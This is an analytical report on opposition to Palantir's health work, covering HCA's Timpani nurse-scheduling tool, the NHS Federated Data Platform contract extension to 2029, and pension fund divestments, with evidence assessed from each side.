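A cost target can leave the ward short of nurses even when the patient forecast is right. Five nurses on 12-hour shifts work 60 hours, or 2.4 hours for each of the 25 patients. Suppose the finance department sets a limit of 2.2 hours. The ward may then use 55 hours, which is enough for four nurses but not five. Three of the four will have six patients and the fourth will have seven. Because the ward schedules nurses for whole shifts, an 8 per cent cut in the target removes a fifth of them. If there are 30 patients instead of 25, two nurses will have seven and two will have eight.

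The public accounts of Timpani give no staffing ratios or cost limits, so there is no direct evidence that HCA uses it in this way. But cost is part of its appeal. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, HCA's Mangesh Patil said Timpani gives "better insight into labor, productivity and other critical staffing processes". Palantir promises in its sales material that hospitals can "see more patients at lower costs with the same or better quality", and lists nurse scheduling among the uses that bring benefits fastest.

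### Does Palantir manage a fifth of US hospital beds?

In August 2026, NNU stated as fact that Palantir "manages more than one-fifth of U.S. hospital beds". In April, the union had attributed the figure to a Palantir executive, who put the share at 21 per cent in August 2024. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee also attribute it to the company's executives, but their footnote names a Forbes article about a lawsuit and links to a different article.

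Palantir has given other figures. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, put its share at 13 per cent of beds in 2023, according to Newsio. The Milken Institute's speaker biography *Jeremy David* says the customers of Palantir's head of US healthcare account for more than 16 per cent of the US system "by admissions". These figures do not necessarily conflict, since they come from different dates and a hospital's share of admissions can differ from its share of beds. But they all come from Palantir or its staff, and none includes a list of hospitals that an outsider could use to check the total.

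The 21 per cent probably includes every bed in every hospital group that buys something from Palantir. HCA expected to have Timpani at just over 100 sites by the end of 2025, so many of its hospitals cannot have been using it in August 2024. The Cleveland Clinic has 23 hospitals, but when it described its Virtual Command Center, the bed and staffing tools were running at four of them. Palantir may also be counting the beds of MaineHealth, whose only known use of the software is for dealing with insurers.

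The word "manages" is therefore misleading. In some hospitals, Palantir's software shows managers which beds are free. In others it drafts nurses' shifts, and in some it has nothing to do with beds. It would be fairer to say that, by Palantir's estimate, its customers have about a fifth of US hospital beds.

### Schedules: what nurses and managers report

HCA said in 2025 that Timpani met nurses' requests for particular days off 98 per cent of the time. The program had about 7,000 daily users. In 2023, HCA said that the time managers spent drawing up a schedule had fallen from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. Schlosser's *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* later put the time at two to three hours per scheduling cycle with a tool, apparently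 Timpani, that covers more than 1,000 nursing departments. If a cycle lasts about a month, each department still saves between 7 and 18 hours a month.

Twenter (2026), in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, reported complaints from nurses at several HCA sites about ignored shift preferences and staffing. In November the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a study of hospital software that used Timpani as a main case. According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the study, nurses told the researchers that Timpani had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and, on one occasion, left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. If those were 12-hour shifts, which are common in US hospitals, the nurses would have worked 72 hours in six days.

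Both sides could be right. If each of the 7,000 users asked for two days off a month, a success rate of 98 per cent would still mean 280 refusals every month, so the union could easily find examples. The figure also covers only days that nurses asked to have off. A request for one Sunday off counts as a success even if the nurse then works from Monday to Saturday. HCA did not say how many requests managers met when they wrote the schedules by hand, so the 98 per cent does not show that Timpani is an improvement.

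The complaint about six shifts in a row is the most telling, because a rule-based scheduling program could easily include a rule against them. Either HCA set no limit, it set a loose one, or someone overrode it. HCA could fix any of these without changing supplier. Understaffing is harder to attribute, because a ward can be short-staffed due to a poor forecast, a cost target, illness or a shortage of nurses to schedule.

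*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), the AI Now study, draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. Focus groups are good at finding problems that a company's figures leave out, but they cannot measure how often those problems occur. The nurses in the study belonged to unions, and NNU was already campaigning against Timpani. HCA's evidence is biased in the other direction. Two of the three hospital staff it quotes praising Timpani draw up or review schedules, so they gain most from the time saved. The third, Lenora King, a practical nurse in Florida, needed a couple of weeks to get used to the program and now values its "convenience".

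An HCA executive said the scheduling tool "has a lot of potential" but had brought challenges, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role*.

### The missing study

No published independent study appears to have measured what Timpani does to staffing levels or patients. The Cleveland Clinic's staff say their system is quicker and more accurate than phone calls, but the clinic's account includes no figures. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee mention a claim, taken from a newsletter called Daily Palantir, that Mount Sinai cut the average patient's stay by a day and a half.

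HCA could produce better evidence on Timpani because it introduced the program in stages. It could compare nursing hours per patient, refused requests, resignations, falls and infections at hospitals that already had the program with those at similar hospitals still waiting for it. Michael Cuffe, HCA's chief clinical officer, told Justice that the company already tries new ideas in one division, usually 10 or 15 hospitals, and spreads them once it sees "with absolute statistical certainty" that they improve care. HCA hospitals also took part in large published trials of ways to prevent infection. A similar trial of Timpani could confirm or refute many of the nurses' complaints.

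Regulators do not require one. HCA has sent another algorithm, which reads fetal heart monitoring strips, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Scheduling software generally does not go through that kind of review, even though the number of nurses on a ward affects patients' safety. In a brief on apps for hiring nurses shift by shift, Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda call this a "regulatory gap". Nurses may doubt that the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 80 per cent of US hospitals, would look into the question impartially, because in May 2025 it announced a long-term partnership with Palantir to change how it collects and uses safety data.

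### Bed placement and clinical judgement

There is much less evidence that Palantir's software puts patients in the wrong beds. Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse at the San Francisco march, told Gazetteer SF that the software often sends patients to infection rooms they do not need. "Then you get infection patients and we don't have beds for them," she said. The harm is plausible, and some Palantir products recommend beds, including one at Tampa General. But Lloyd works in primary care for Adventist Health, which is not among the customers campaigners have identified, and the article does not name a hospital where the mistakes happened. One nurse's account is a reason to check the placement records, but it cannot show that such errors are frequent.

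The complaint about clinical judgement is better founded, though the two sides describe different things. NNU says Timpani takes staffing decisions away from local managers and gives them to "an anonymous office in Nashville", where HCA has its headquarters. HCA says managers review every schedule. Chesaney Leach, a nursing director at one of its Tennessee hospitals, promised staff worried about machine errors that she would check the schedules herself.

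A manager may have the authority to swap one nurse for another but not to add a sixth to a shift that the scheduling program has set at five. If so, HCA's statement would be true and the union's complaint would still be fair. Wells and Park open their study with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the program. Her story illustrates what nurses complain about but doesn't prove that it happened at a particular hospital. HCA could largely settle this point by publishing who can raise the number of nurses on a shift, and how quickly.

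Nurses have reason to care who sets staffing numbers. HCA's descriptions of Timpani mention expected patient demand, skills and preferences, but not how ill the patients are. A nurse may see at the start of a shift that two of her five patients need almost constant attention. In *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, by Michael Kennedy and Cockerell, Kennedy describes how another system, not identified as Palantir's, gave patients scores that nobody understood. He says nurses could no longer use a score to argue that a very sick patient needed a dedicated nurse. Palantir says it understands the danger. "If you treat nurses and patients like widgets, you're going to lose," said Jeremy David, who led its early hospital work.

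### Patient data and nurses' data

There is no published evidence that HCA's Palantir software passes patients' records to ICE, though many nurses fear it does. NNU says HCA and MaineHealth have refused to tell nurses how they protect patients' and workers' data, which leaves nurses unable to answer patients who ask. The fear can do harm even if no records are shared, because immigrants who believe a hospital will report them may stay away when they are ill.

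A more immediate question is how Timpani uses the nurses' own data. Writing a schedule requires an estimate of patient numbers, without names or diagnoses, but it also requires a detailed record of each nurse. In 2023 HCA was already using the platform to study why nurses leave. By 2025 it wanted to use Timpani to identify "outstanding colleagues" who pick up extra shifts or help on other wards, though the same records would also identify nurses who never do.

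Many of the nurses marching in San Francisco did not know whether their own hospital used Palantir. Natasha Kaur, who works for Kaiser Permanente, another large health system, worried that AI would take nurses off shifts to save money, but campaigners have not identified Kaiser as a Palantir customer. The nurses' complaints therefore reflect both experience and fear, and only those based on experience are evidence about the software.

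Their uncertainty is understandable, because Palantir's name rarely appears on the screen. HCA nurses know Timpani from an app called HCA Inspire. TeleTracking, which sells bed management software to hospitals, agreed in 2025 to build Palantir's Foundry and AIP into its platform (TeleTracking and Palantir, 2025). A hospital could therefore use Palantir's technology through another supplier without its nurses knowing.

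### The protests of 27 August 2026

NNU's protests on 27 August were its largest coordinated action against Palantir until then, according to *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026). They took place in Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Portland (Maine), Asheville (North Carolina), Austin and New Orleans. The union demanded that hospitals and elected officials cut ties with the company immediately.

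At every protest, nurses set out 50 pairs of baby shoes on the road. Each pair stood for ten babies that, by the union's count, immigration agencies had detained since Trump returned to office. The nurses also displayed enlarged copies of notes by some of the 6,000 children the union says the agencies had detained in that time. The displays emphasized ICE, although the union's demands were mostly about hospitals. NNU's president, Jamie Brown, connected the two by contrasting public spending on detention with the cuts hospitals faced under the 2025 budget law.

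Local groups picked their own targets. Nurses in Chicago rallied outside the Cook County pension board to call on it to sell its Palantir shares, and blocked a street for about 15 minutes. In Austin, nurses marched along South Congress Avenue to the offices of 8VC, the venture capital firm of Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026). Cathy Kennedy of NNU told Kolhatkar that two busloads came to Palo Alto from Sacramento, carrying giant sticking plasters with the words "Cut Palantir". Members of the electrical workers' union UE joined the nurses in Washington and Chicago, according to UE (2026).

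### Whether any private hospital group has changed course

No private hospital group appears to have dropped Palantir because of the campaign. In April, NNU leafleted, or at least planned to leaflet, guests at a Nashville gala linked to HCA's founding family. Around the start of May, nurses in Maine called on MaineHealth to cancel its contract. HCA kept extending Timpani throughout the year. On 1 December, WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that HCA nurses from around the country would protest in Tampa the next day, again demanding an end to the contracts. They now argued that the software's purpose was to cut staff.

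HCA is harder to pressure than New York's public hospitals. Its managers do not have to explain a contract to a city council, and campaigners cannot obtain its contracts through a public records request. HCA would also lose more by dropping Palantir, because it would have to replace a program that writes schedules in more than 130 hospitals, while New York had to replace only a billing tool.

Unlike the New York campaigners, the union can apply pressure through contract negotiations, since it represents nurses at 19 HCA hospitals. It could bargain for a limit on consecutive shifts, a right for the nurse in charge to call in extra staff, and access to the records of refused requests. These terms would address the best-supported complaints about Timpani, and would still protect nurses if HCA replaced Palantir with another supplier. They would not satisfy members who object to Palantir because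 of ICE or Gaza.

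## The National Health Service in England

On 16 November 2026 the UK government announced that Palantir would keep supplying the English health service's main data platform until March 2029, when a new contract would replace it. Campaigners had wanted Palantir out two years sooner. Outsiders can judge this contract much better than HCA's. The National Health Service (NHS), like New York's hospitals, is a public customer, so MPs could question the officials in charge of the contract. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, also publishes figures on what the software achieves.

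### The platform and the data in it

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026). The other members are Accenture, PwC, NECS and Carnall Farrar. The contract is usually said to be worth up to £330 million over seven years, though the MP who opened a debate on it in April 2026 put it at nearly £500 million, according to Westminster Brief's *NHS Federated Data Platform*.

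The Federated Data Platform (FDP) connects records that a hospital keeps in separate systems, without copying everything into one national database. Each participating NHS trust (a public body that usually runs several hospitals) and integrated care board (which plans local services) has its own version. The trust or board is the legal controller of the data in its version, and Palantir processes that data on the controller's instructions.

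If a patient cancels a knee operation two days before, for instance, a booking clerk can use the FDP to offer the slot to someone who has waited a long time and is fit for surgery. Other tools flag waiting-list entries that look out of date, show why patients who are well enough to leave are still in hospital, and track cancer patients through tests and treatment. The platform does not replace medical records and does not hold most GP records.

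Joining the platform does not open a trust's records to every other trust. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, told MPs in June that the platform was like a bank vault with a separate safety deposit box for each organisation, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Trusts can still share data for a common purpose. Every hospital trust in Greater Manchester uses a "single queue" tool for diagnostic tests, which apparently lets them manage their patients as one list. Trusts also send data to a national version of the platform, which NHS England uses for planning. Names, NHS numbers and other identifying details are removed in the process, according to Powell.

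### What Palantir's engineers can reach

Those details are not removed straight away. Data on its way to the national version passes through the National Data Integration Tenant. Martin Wrigley, a member of the Commons science committee who joined the June hearing, said that records there were readable and identifiable. He also cited a Financial Times report that NHS England had stopped making engineers, some of whom work for Palantir, ask permission for each project and had given them administrator access.

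Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, replied that nobody could enter the system without a legitimate purpose and that access was time-limited and open to audit. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data, added that outside contractors had to renew their access every three months and that a separate team checked the logs. Wrigley pointed out that this team is also part of NHS England. Neither Gill nor Bhayat denied that Palantir's engineers could reach identifiable records.

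Gill did apologise for a mistake in NHS England's assessment of the privacy risks, which had described the people with access as NHS staff when they included outside support staff. NHS England had also given incorrect information about access to the National Data Guardian, the independent adviser on the use of health data, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). Gill said it was only a documentation error, because nobody's access had changed. But patients and their advisers rely on such documents to learn who can see their records, and this one left out the people they were most worried about. The government has since updated its privacy notices and given MPs more detail on which engineers have access, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

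Nobody at the hearing alleged that an engineer had misused patients' records or passed them to another Palantir customer.

### The benefits NHS England reports

In April 2026 a health minister told MPs that the platform could produce benefits worth up to £2.4 billion over time. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) gives the results to the end of March 2026.

| Tool | Trusts reporting benefits | Result | How NHS England measures it |
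|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre scheduling | 39 | 111,589 additional patients had procedures | Comparison with an earlier period without the FDP |
| Inpatient waiting list | 37 | 87,842 requests to remove a patient | Running total |
| Outpatient waiting list | 16 | 218,389 requests to remove a patient | Running total |
| Checks on waits for non-urgent care | 27 | 993,477 people removed from the list | Running total |
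| Discharge planning (OPTICA) | 25 | 15.25 per cent fewer days of delay for patients in hospital at least 21 days | 12 months before and after |
| Cancer 360 | 2 | 6.8 per cent improvement against the 28-day diagnosis target | 12 months before, up to 12 months after |

The figure for operations is the most impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the operations the software made possible. Suppose a hospital operated on 10,000 people in the year before it installed the scheduling tool and 10,800 in the year after. If operations at similar hospitals without the tool rose by 6 per cent over the same period, 600 of the 800 additional patients would probably have had their operations anyway. Such increases were likely because hospitals were recovering from the pandemic. Wrigley told the hearing that an article in the British Medical Journal had questioned one trust's results partly on these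 grounds.

Another weakness of waiting-list figures is that a list can shorten without patients being treated any sooner. Hennessy explained that many of the people removed are "ghost patients", who have died, have already been treated or no longer need treatment. If a list of 1,000 includes 100 ghosts, removing them shortens it by a tenth. But a hospital that treats 30 people a week will still need 30 weeks to treat the other 900, unless it had been wasting appointments on the ghosts. Accurate lists are worth having, but Hennessy agreed that hospitals can correct them without the FDP. The 993,477 removals also include people who left the list because they had been treated, so they were not all errors.

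The discharge results are more persuasive because they compare periods of equal length and measure something patients notice. If long-stay patients used to spend an average of ten days in hospital after doctors declared them fit to leave, a 15 per cent cut would reduce that to about eight and a half. Part of the fall could have other causes, though, such as more care home places. NHS England also says that OPTICA helped 348,084 patients leave hospital, but that figure counts everyone discharged using the tool, and nearly all of them would have gone home eventually without it.

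The cancer results come from only two trusts, so they say little about what would happen elsewhere.

Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, told MPs that nobody could be sure of the benefits without an evaluation of "what might have happened anyway". Asked whether she was sceptical, she answered, "I don't think we know yet." NHS England has commissioned independent experts from Imperial College London to evaluate the benefits, according to its *Evaluation*, and they will deliver their final report in 2029. Until then, NHS England could compare trusts that have a tool with similar trusts that do not, as HCA could with Timpani.

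Two MPs at the hearing also cited a Financial Times analysis of the benefits, published that day, but described its findings differently. Andrew George said Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, had cut its outpatient waiting list by 84 per cent, while results had worsened at about a third of trusts. Ben Coleman, whose constituency includes the hospital, said the trust accounted for 84 per cent of the platform's benefit. At least one of them had probably misread the figure. Both accounts suggest that the benefits vary widely between hospitals, which a national total does not show.

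### Why some organisations prefer their own systems

Greater Manchester's integrated care board does not use the FDP, although its hospitals do. Hennessy told MPs that the board's own technology could match anything Palantir's platform offered a board and also included records from GPs and adult social care. The board had spent years persuading patients and GPs to agree to that. Leeds, Dorset, Kent, London and the Thames Valley also have their own shared data systems, though Hennessy would not confirm Wrigley's estimate that such systems cover at least 30 per cent of the population.

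A survey of Hennessy's professional network found that the FDP helped organisations that were "less digitally mature". A hospital that runs on spreadsheets and paper will gain from almost any modern system. Hennessy called the FDP a "jack of all trades, master of none" but said it "absolutely benefits some of its users". Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of NHS England and the health department, replied that most hospitals have nothing as good.

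Cost is another reason to hesitate. NHS England's *Information for acute trusts* describes the platform as "already fully funded", including licences and support, but Hennessy objected that nobody had established the total local cost of adopting it. A trust still has to pay staff to connect its systems and correct its data, and may face bills if national funding ends.

By the end of May, 139 trusts were using the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 of the 36 care boards. Thompson took the number of trusts using it as a sign that they wanted it. But NHS England had told trusts in its October 2025 planning guidance that they "should" join. Officials said at the hearing that this was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them. A manager reading the guidance might not have realised that, so the sign-ups are weak evidence that trusts wanted the platform.

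The official target also changed. In February the minister Merron (2026) said in a written answer, *NHS Trusts*, that the programme was on track to support adoption by 85 per cent of all NHS trusts by March. In June Bhayat told the committee that the 85 per cent applied only to the 134 acute trusts, which treat physical illness. The programme met that target, with 117 trusts, or 87 per cent. One MP counted roughly 205 trusts in total, of which 117 is 57 per cent.

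### The opposition

Doctors and health campaigners had objected to Palantir long before the protests of 1 October. The British Medical Association, the main doctors' union, passed a resolution against the company's role in 2025. Medact published a briefing on the company and NHS data in March 2026. A petition against the contract gathered more than 200,000 signatures. Replying for the government to a parliamentary question about Medact's concerns over privacy and data management, Ahmed (2026) said that privacy by design was a core principle of the platform and that NHS England constantly assessed the risks.

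MPs gave the campaign more weight, partly because their main objection did not depend on a view of Gaza or ICE. On 3 June the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to leave the contract in 2027 and either build a replacement itself or find a British supplier. In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), it called that presence an "unacceptable point of weakness". Its full report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), made the same criticism of dependence on Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. By this argument, Palantir would be a risk even if it had no military customers, because a foreign company, or its government, could withdraw a service that British hospitals need.

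The health committee reached the same conclusion in July, after its hearing. It wrote to Gill that finding another system by the spring would be in the "interest of public confidence", according to the Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. In a motion that month, UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), 33 MPs complained that the NHS was paying a subscription for something it did not really own and called for a funded plan to leave.

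In June Gill had dismissed objections to the company itself. She told the committee that the NHS could not run procurement on "political preference or opinion", and had to consider evidence, capability, value for money and the law. This is a reasonable rule for a public buyer, because a minister who could reject a supplier for its founders' politics could also do so for its personal connections.

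But mistrust of a supplier can also make its product work less well. By September Gill's successor, James Frith, was telling MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of sharing their data, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). That is only about one person in a thousand in England, but Frith had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with his own department's contract. One MP, citing a report in The Guardian, told the June hearing that officials had also warned an earlier health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform.

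In a letter to Frith in October, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, supported the platform's aims but advised ministers to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when choosing suppliers, to publish clear evidence of benefits and limitations, and to address the risk of dependence on one company. She did not recommend either keeping or ending the contract, according to the National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026).

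### The break clause

The "break clause" at the centre of the campaign was a choice about whether to extend the contract. The contract began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment, after which the government could extend it by two years, then one year, then one more, up to March 2031. To decline the first extension, the government had to notify Palantir at least 90 days before March 2027, which meant by December 2026. Campaigners usually gave the date as February 2027.

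This made leaving legally simple, since ministers did not have to show that Palantir had done anything wrong, but leaving was much harder in practice. Bhayat told MPs that the original procurement had taken over 15 months from full business case to completion. To repeat that by March 2027, the NHS would have had to start in December 2025, and it would still have needed time to install the new system. Newer procurement law might have made the process faster, but Bhayat could not say whether a replacement would be ready in time.

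The experts at the hearing were somewhat more hopeful. Hennessy thought it was not too late, depending on what the NHS wanted to buy, and that common standards and a mixture of suppliers would be easier to arrange than another all-in-one product. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, said Britain had the talent to build an equivalent but that a fully British system by the spring would be "a stretch".

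Coleman pressed officials to decide by the summer, because a decision in December would leave almost no time for anyone else to bid. They answered that a review of the contract would finish in early autumn. *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government had said in early June that it might use the break clause. In October the government had still neither promised to use the clause nor ruled it out.

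By then the delay had become an argument for keeping Palantir. The review concluded that replacing the company within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That conclusion was almost certainly right, but the contract had included the choice from the start, and the government could have prepared an alternative before the review began. An earlier decision would have helped, although even one made on the day of the hearing would have left only nine months.

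### What the government decided

The government did not use the break clause. Frith told MPs on 16 November that the contract would run for two more years, which he called "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, drawing on reporting by POLITICO). The competition for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. It will favour open standards and systems that work with one another.

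Frith's reason for leaving in the end was similar to the science committee's. He said "We must avoid over-dependence" and that the NHS should not be "locked into any single technology". He did not adopt the campaign's moral case against Palantir.

Campaigners had demanded that the contract end in early 2027 and that Palantir have no further role. The contract is instead due to end in 2029, and Palantir could still win the one that replaces it. Frith did not say whether the company may bid, but Thompson had told MPs in June that nothing prevented it from bidding for government work.

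Foreign companies will be able to bid alongside British ones, so the role of British companies is less certain than some summaries suggest. AFSC records that the contract will end in 2029 and that UK firms will be able to take over parts of it. *WIN* (2026), from the British legal campaign group Good Law Project, describes a search for UK firms to replace Palantir. Frith did say he wanted more room for British technology.

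The contract apparently offered no extension shorter than two years. The government also said it would end the contract in March 2029 rather than use the two further one-year options. This is a real concession to critics, since Palantir could otherwise have kept the work until 2031.

The timetable makes the concession look less secure. If the competition begins in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to change systems. If it begins after September 2027, it will finish after Palantir's contract expires. Good Law Project says the transition process will start in January 2027, so the NHS can do some preparation early, such as deciding which tools it needs and writing down how they work. But Thompson told MPs that nobody can plan the technical change properly until the winner is known. If the competition runs late, ministers will be under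 pressure to use one of the spare years.

The Imperial team's final report is also due in 2029. Unless the evaluators publish useful results before then, the NHS will choose its next platform with little more independent evidence about the first one than it had when it extended the contract.

### The cost and risk of switching

The government does not appear to have published an estimate of what switching suppliers would cost. If the NHS spread the full £330 million evenly over seven years, two more years with Palantir would cost about £94 million. Leaving would have saved less than that, because the NHS would have had to pay a new supplier and, for a time, probably both suppliers.

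Thompson said that moving from one large system to another takes one to three years, usually while the procurement is under way. The NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up. Hospitals would get no new tools during that time, and the ones they already use for theatre lists, discharges and vaccination programmes would have to keep working. The replacement might also be worse.

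What the NHS could take to a new supplier depends on what it owns. Gill and Bhayat said it owns the intellectual property in the tools and the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things such as patients, dates and beds. If so, a new supplier would not have to start from nothing. But Palantir's software also translates that model into its own ontology, and Wrigley, who had read the contract, said the contract gave Palantir sole ownership of its "know-how". Shadbolt advised MPs to get a guarantee that the NHS's model contained nothing belonging to Palantir. In Hennessy's comparison, a trust that moves to another vault can take its data but may have to leave behind some of the tools it used to organise them.

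Greater Manchester built its system from separate components and can replace one without disturbing the rest. Trusts that went straight from spreadsheets to the FDP would find it hardest to leave, because they have no older system to fall back on. They also benefit most from the platform, so its successes and the NHS's dependence on it grow together. Two more years of expansion will increase both, unless trusts adopt the open standards that Frith has promised.

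Staff cuts will also make it harder for the NHS to build a replacement or check suppliers' claims. The government has asked care boards to cut their costs by half, and Hennessy said they had lost digital specialists the NHS needed. Gill pointed out in June that other parts of government had already left Palantir, including Homes for Ukraine, a scheme to house refugees. Those exits show that public bodies can leave, but the NHS, unlike the refugee scheme, would have to keep 139 hospital trusts running during the move.

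### Who claimed the decision as a victory

Palantir welcomed the extension as "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in the UK over the next two years. Good Law Project also called the announcement a win, because it set an end date.

Other campaigners were less pleased. Hegarty wrote in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), for the legal campaign group Foxglove, that the new process "could" end the contract but that ministers had chosen to continue it when they could have told Palantir to leave. The No Palantir in the NHS coalition complained that the government had refused to remove the company for good, according to Just Treatment's *FDP contract will end, but government refuses to kick Palantir out* (2026). Hegarty's "could" is the more accurate description, given the timetable and the fact that Palantir may bid again.

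The campaign probably had more influence on the end date than on the extension. In June Gill said she was happy with how hospitals were using the FDP. Five months later, after two committees had called for the contract to end and opt-outs had risen, her successor announced a replacement. But the government had other reasons to look for one. The chancellor wanted public bodies to buy British AI, and Gill had already told MPs that governments should never depend on a single supplier. The pressure also did not persuade ministers to leave the contract in 2027. A few days before the announcement, Marsden (2026) wrote in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* that they planned to overrule both MPs and medics.

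There is no evidence that the hospital protests of 1 October changed the outcome. NHS England had scheduled its review to finish at about that time, and the review opposed a quick exit for practical reasons. Local campaigners may have more influence during the next two years, because hospital trusts can still decide which of the platform's tools to use. Each trust that keeps a working alternative will make it easier for the NHS to leave Palantir in 2029.

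## Pension funds and other investors

Campaigners ask pension funds to sell their Palantir shares. Selling shares takes no money from the company, unlike ending a hospital's contract. Several European investors have sold their shares since 2024, and a US church voted in June 2026 to do the same. The two largest recent sellers, the Dutch pension fund ABP and the Dutch investment firm Cardano, did not cite ICE or Gaza as the reason. Big US public pension funds have mostly refused to sell.

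### How a pension fund comes to own Palantir

Most US public funds own Palantir because they own a little of almost every large company. An index fund copies a published list of shares, such as the S&P 500, and holds each company in proportion to its market value. Palantir joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, and funds that track the index then had to buy it, whether or not their managers thought it was a good investment.

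A pension fund can end up with a large stake in a controversial company without deciding to invest in it. If a pension fund has $100 billion in an index fund, and Palantir makes up 0.2 per cent of the index, it holds $200 million of Palantir stock. If Palantir's share price triples while other prices stay the same, the holding grows to $600 million without anyone buying another share.

About 30 state-level pension funds hold Palantir shares, according to Purge Palantir research that Moore (2026) published on the news site Sludge in *These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir*. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest US public pension fund, had nearly $734 million of its $560 billion (0.13 per cent) invested in the company. In Britain, the Labour MP Clive Lewis told The Nerve that up to one in three savers may be financing Palantir without knowing it.

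### What a sale does to the company

When a fund sells Palantir shares on the stock market, another investor pays for them, so Palantir neither receives nor loses money. The buyer also gets the votes that come with the shares. If the company were selling new shares to raise money, however, a boycott could leave it with less cash.

ABP's former holding gives an idea of the scale. The fund, which invests for Dutch civil servants and teachers, held €825 million of Palantir about six months before April 2026, according to an NL Times article in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026). A share cost €156.28 on 7 October 2025, according to *Big Money Exits* (2025), a report on another investor's sale. ABP would have had about 5.3 million shares at that price. The valuations that Moore quotes imply that Palantir had about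 2.4 billion shares in total, so the sum is:

- Palantir's market value: 2.4 billion × €156.28 = about €375 billion
- ABP's share of it: €825 million ÷ €375 billion = 0.22 per cent

ABP therefore owned about one share in every 455. The fund had €533.1 billion at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, and the stake made up about 0.15 per cent of that.

The market has absorbed bigger sales. Karp alone sold about $1.4 billion of shares in the weeks around the 2024 US election, Moore reports, and the price still more than doubled in 2025. There are also willing buyers, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. It increased its stake in the same quarter that the country's parliament suspended the fund's ethics council, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank Takes Major Palantir Position Amid Suspension of Council on Ethics*. During the suspension, the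 council could not recommend excluding any company.

If enough investors refused to own Palantir, its share price could fall, and the company would have to give its staff more shares to pay them the same amount. ABP's stake was too small to have much effect by itself. The campaign's more realistic hope is that each sale leads other investors or customers to ask why the shareholder sold.

### How exclusion works

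An exclusion goes further than a sale because it also stops a fund from buying the shares back. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, keeps a list of companies that none of its products may hold. Its staff assess companies using their own research and outside data, and remove those that break its rules from the roughly 4,000 it can invest in. By the end of September 2024 the list had 303 companies, 64 of them excluded over human rights or international law, according to Storebrand's *Sustainable Investment Review* (2024).

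The threat of exclusion can change the behaviour of a company that wants to stay off the list. In late 2023 Storebrand put the German arms maker Rheinmetall under observation because Rheinmetall had just bought a firm that made phosphorus weapons. Rheinmetall stopped making them by July 2024, and Storebrand ended the observation. Storebrand first wrote to Palantir in April 2024 and says it got no answer to that letter or its follow-ups. It excluded Palantir in the third quarter.

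Other investors exclude a company only from funds they market as sustainable or socially responsible, often called ESG (environmental, social and governance) funds. Their ordinary funds can still hold its shares. So "divested" can mean different things, as a comparison of the main sellers shows. The details come from the investors' statements, press reports and AFSC's list of wins.

| Investor | When | Amount | What it covered | Reason given |
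|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storebrand, Norway | Third quarter of 2024 | 262 million crowns ($24 million) | All products | Sales to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territory |
| KBC, Belgium | March 2026 | No figure given | ESG funds | More than 5 per cent of revenue from military contracts |
| Degroof Petercam, Belgium | March 2026 | No figure given | ESG funds | The share does not belong in such funds |
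| Argenta, Belgium | March 2026 | No figure given | All funds | "Sustainability reasons" |
| Cardano, Netherlands | First quarter of 2026 | About $840 million | 89.4 per cent of its shares | Reclassification under its sustainability rules |
| ABP, Netherlands | Reported April 2026 | €825 million when last reported | Whole stake | None specific to Palantir |
| Presbyterian Church (USA) | Vote in June 2026 | About $2.5 million, including GE Aerospace | Whole stake | Contribution to human rights violations |

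### Human rights as the stated reason

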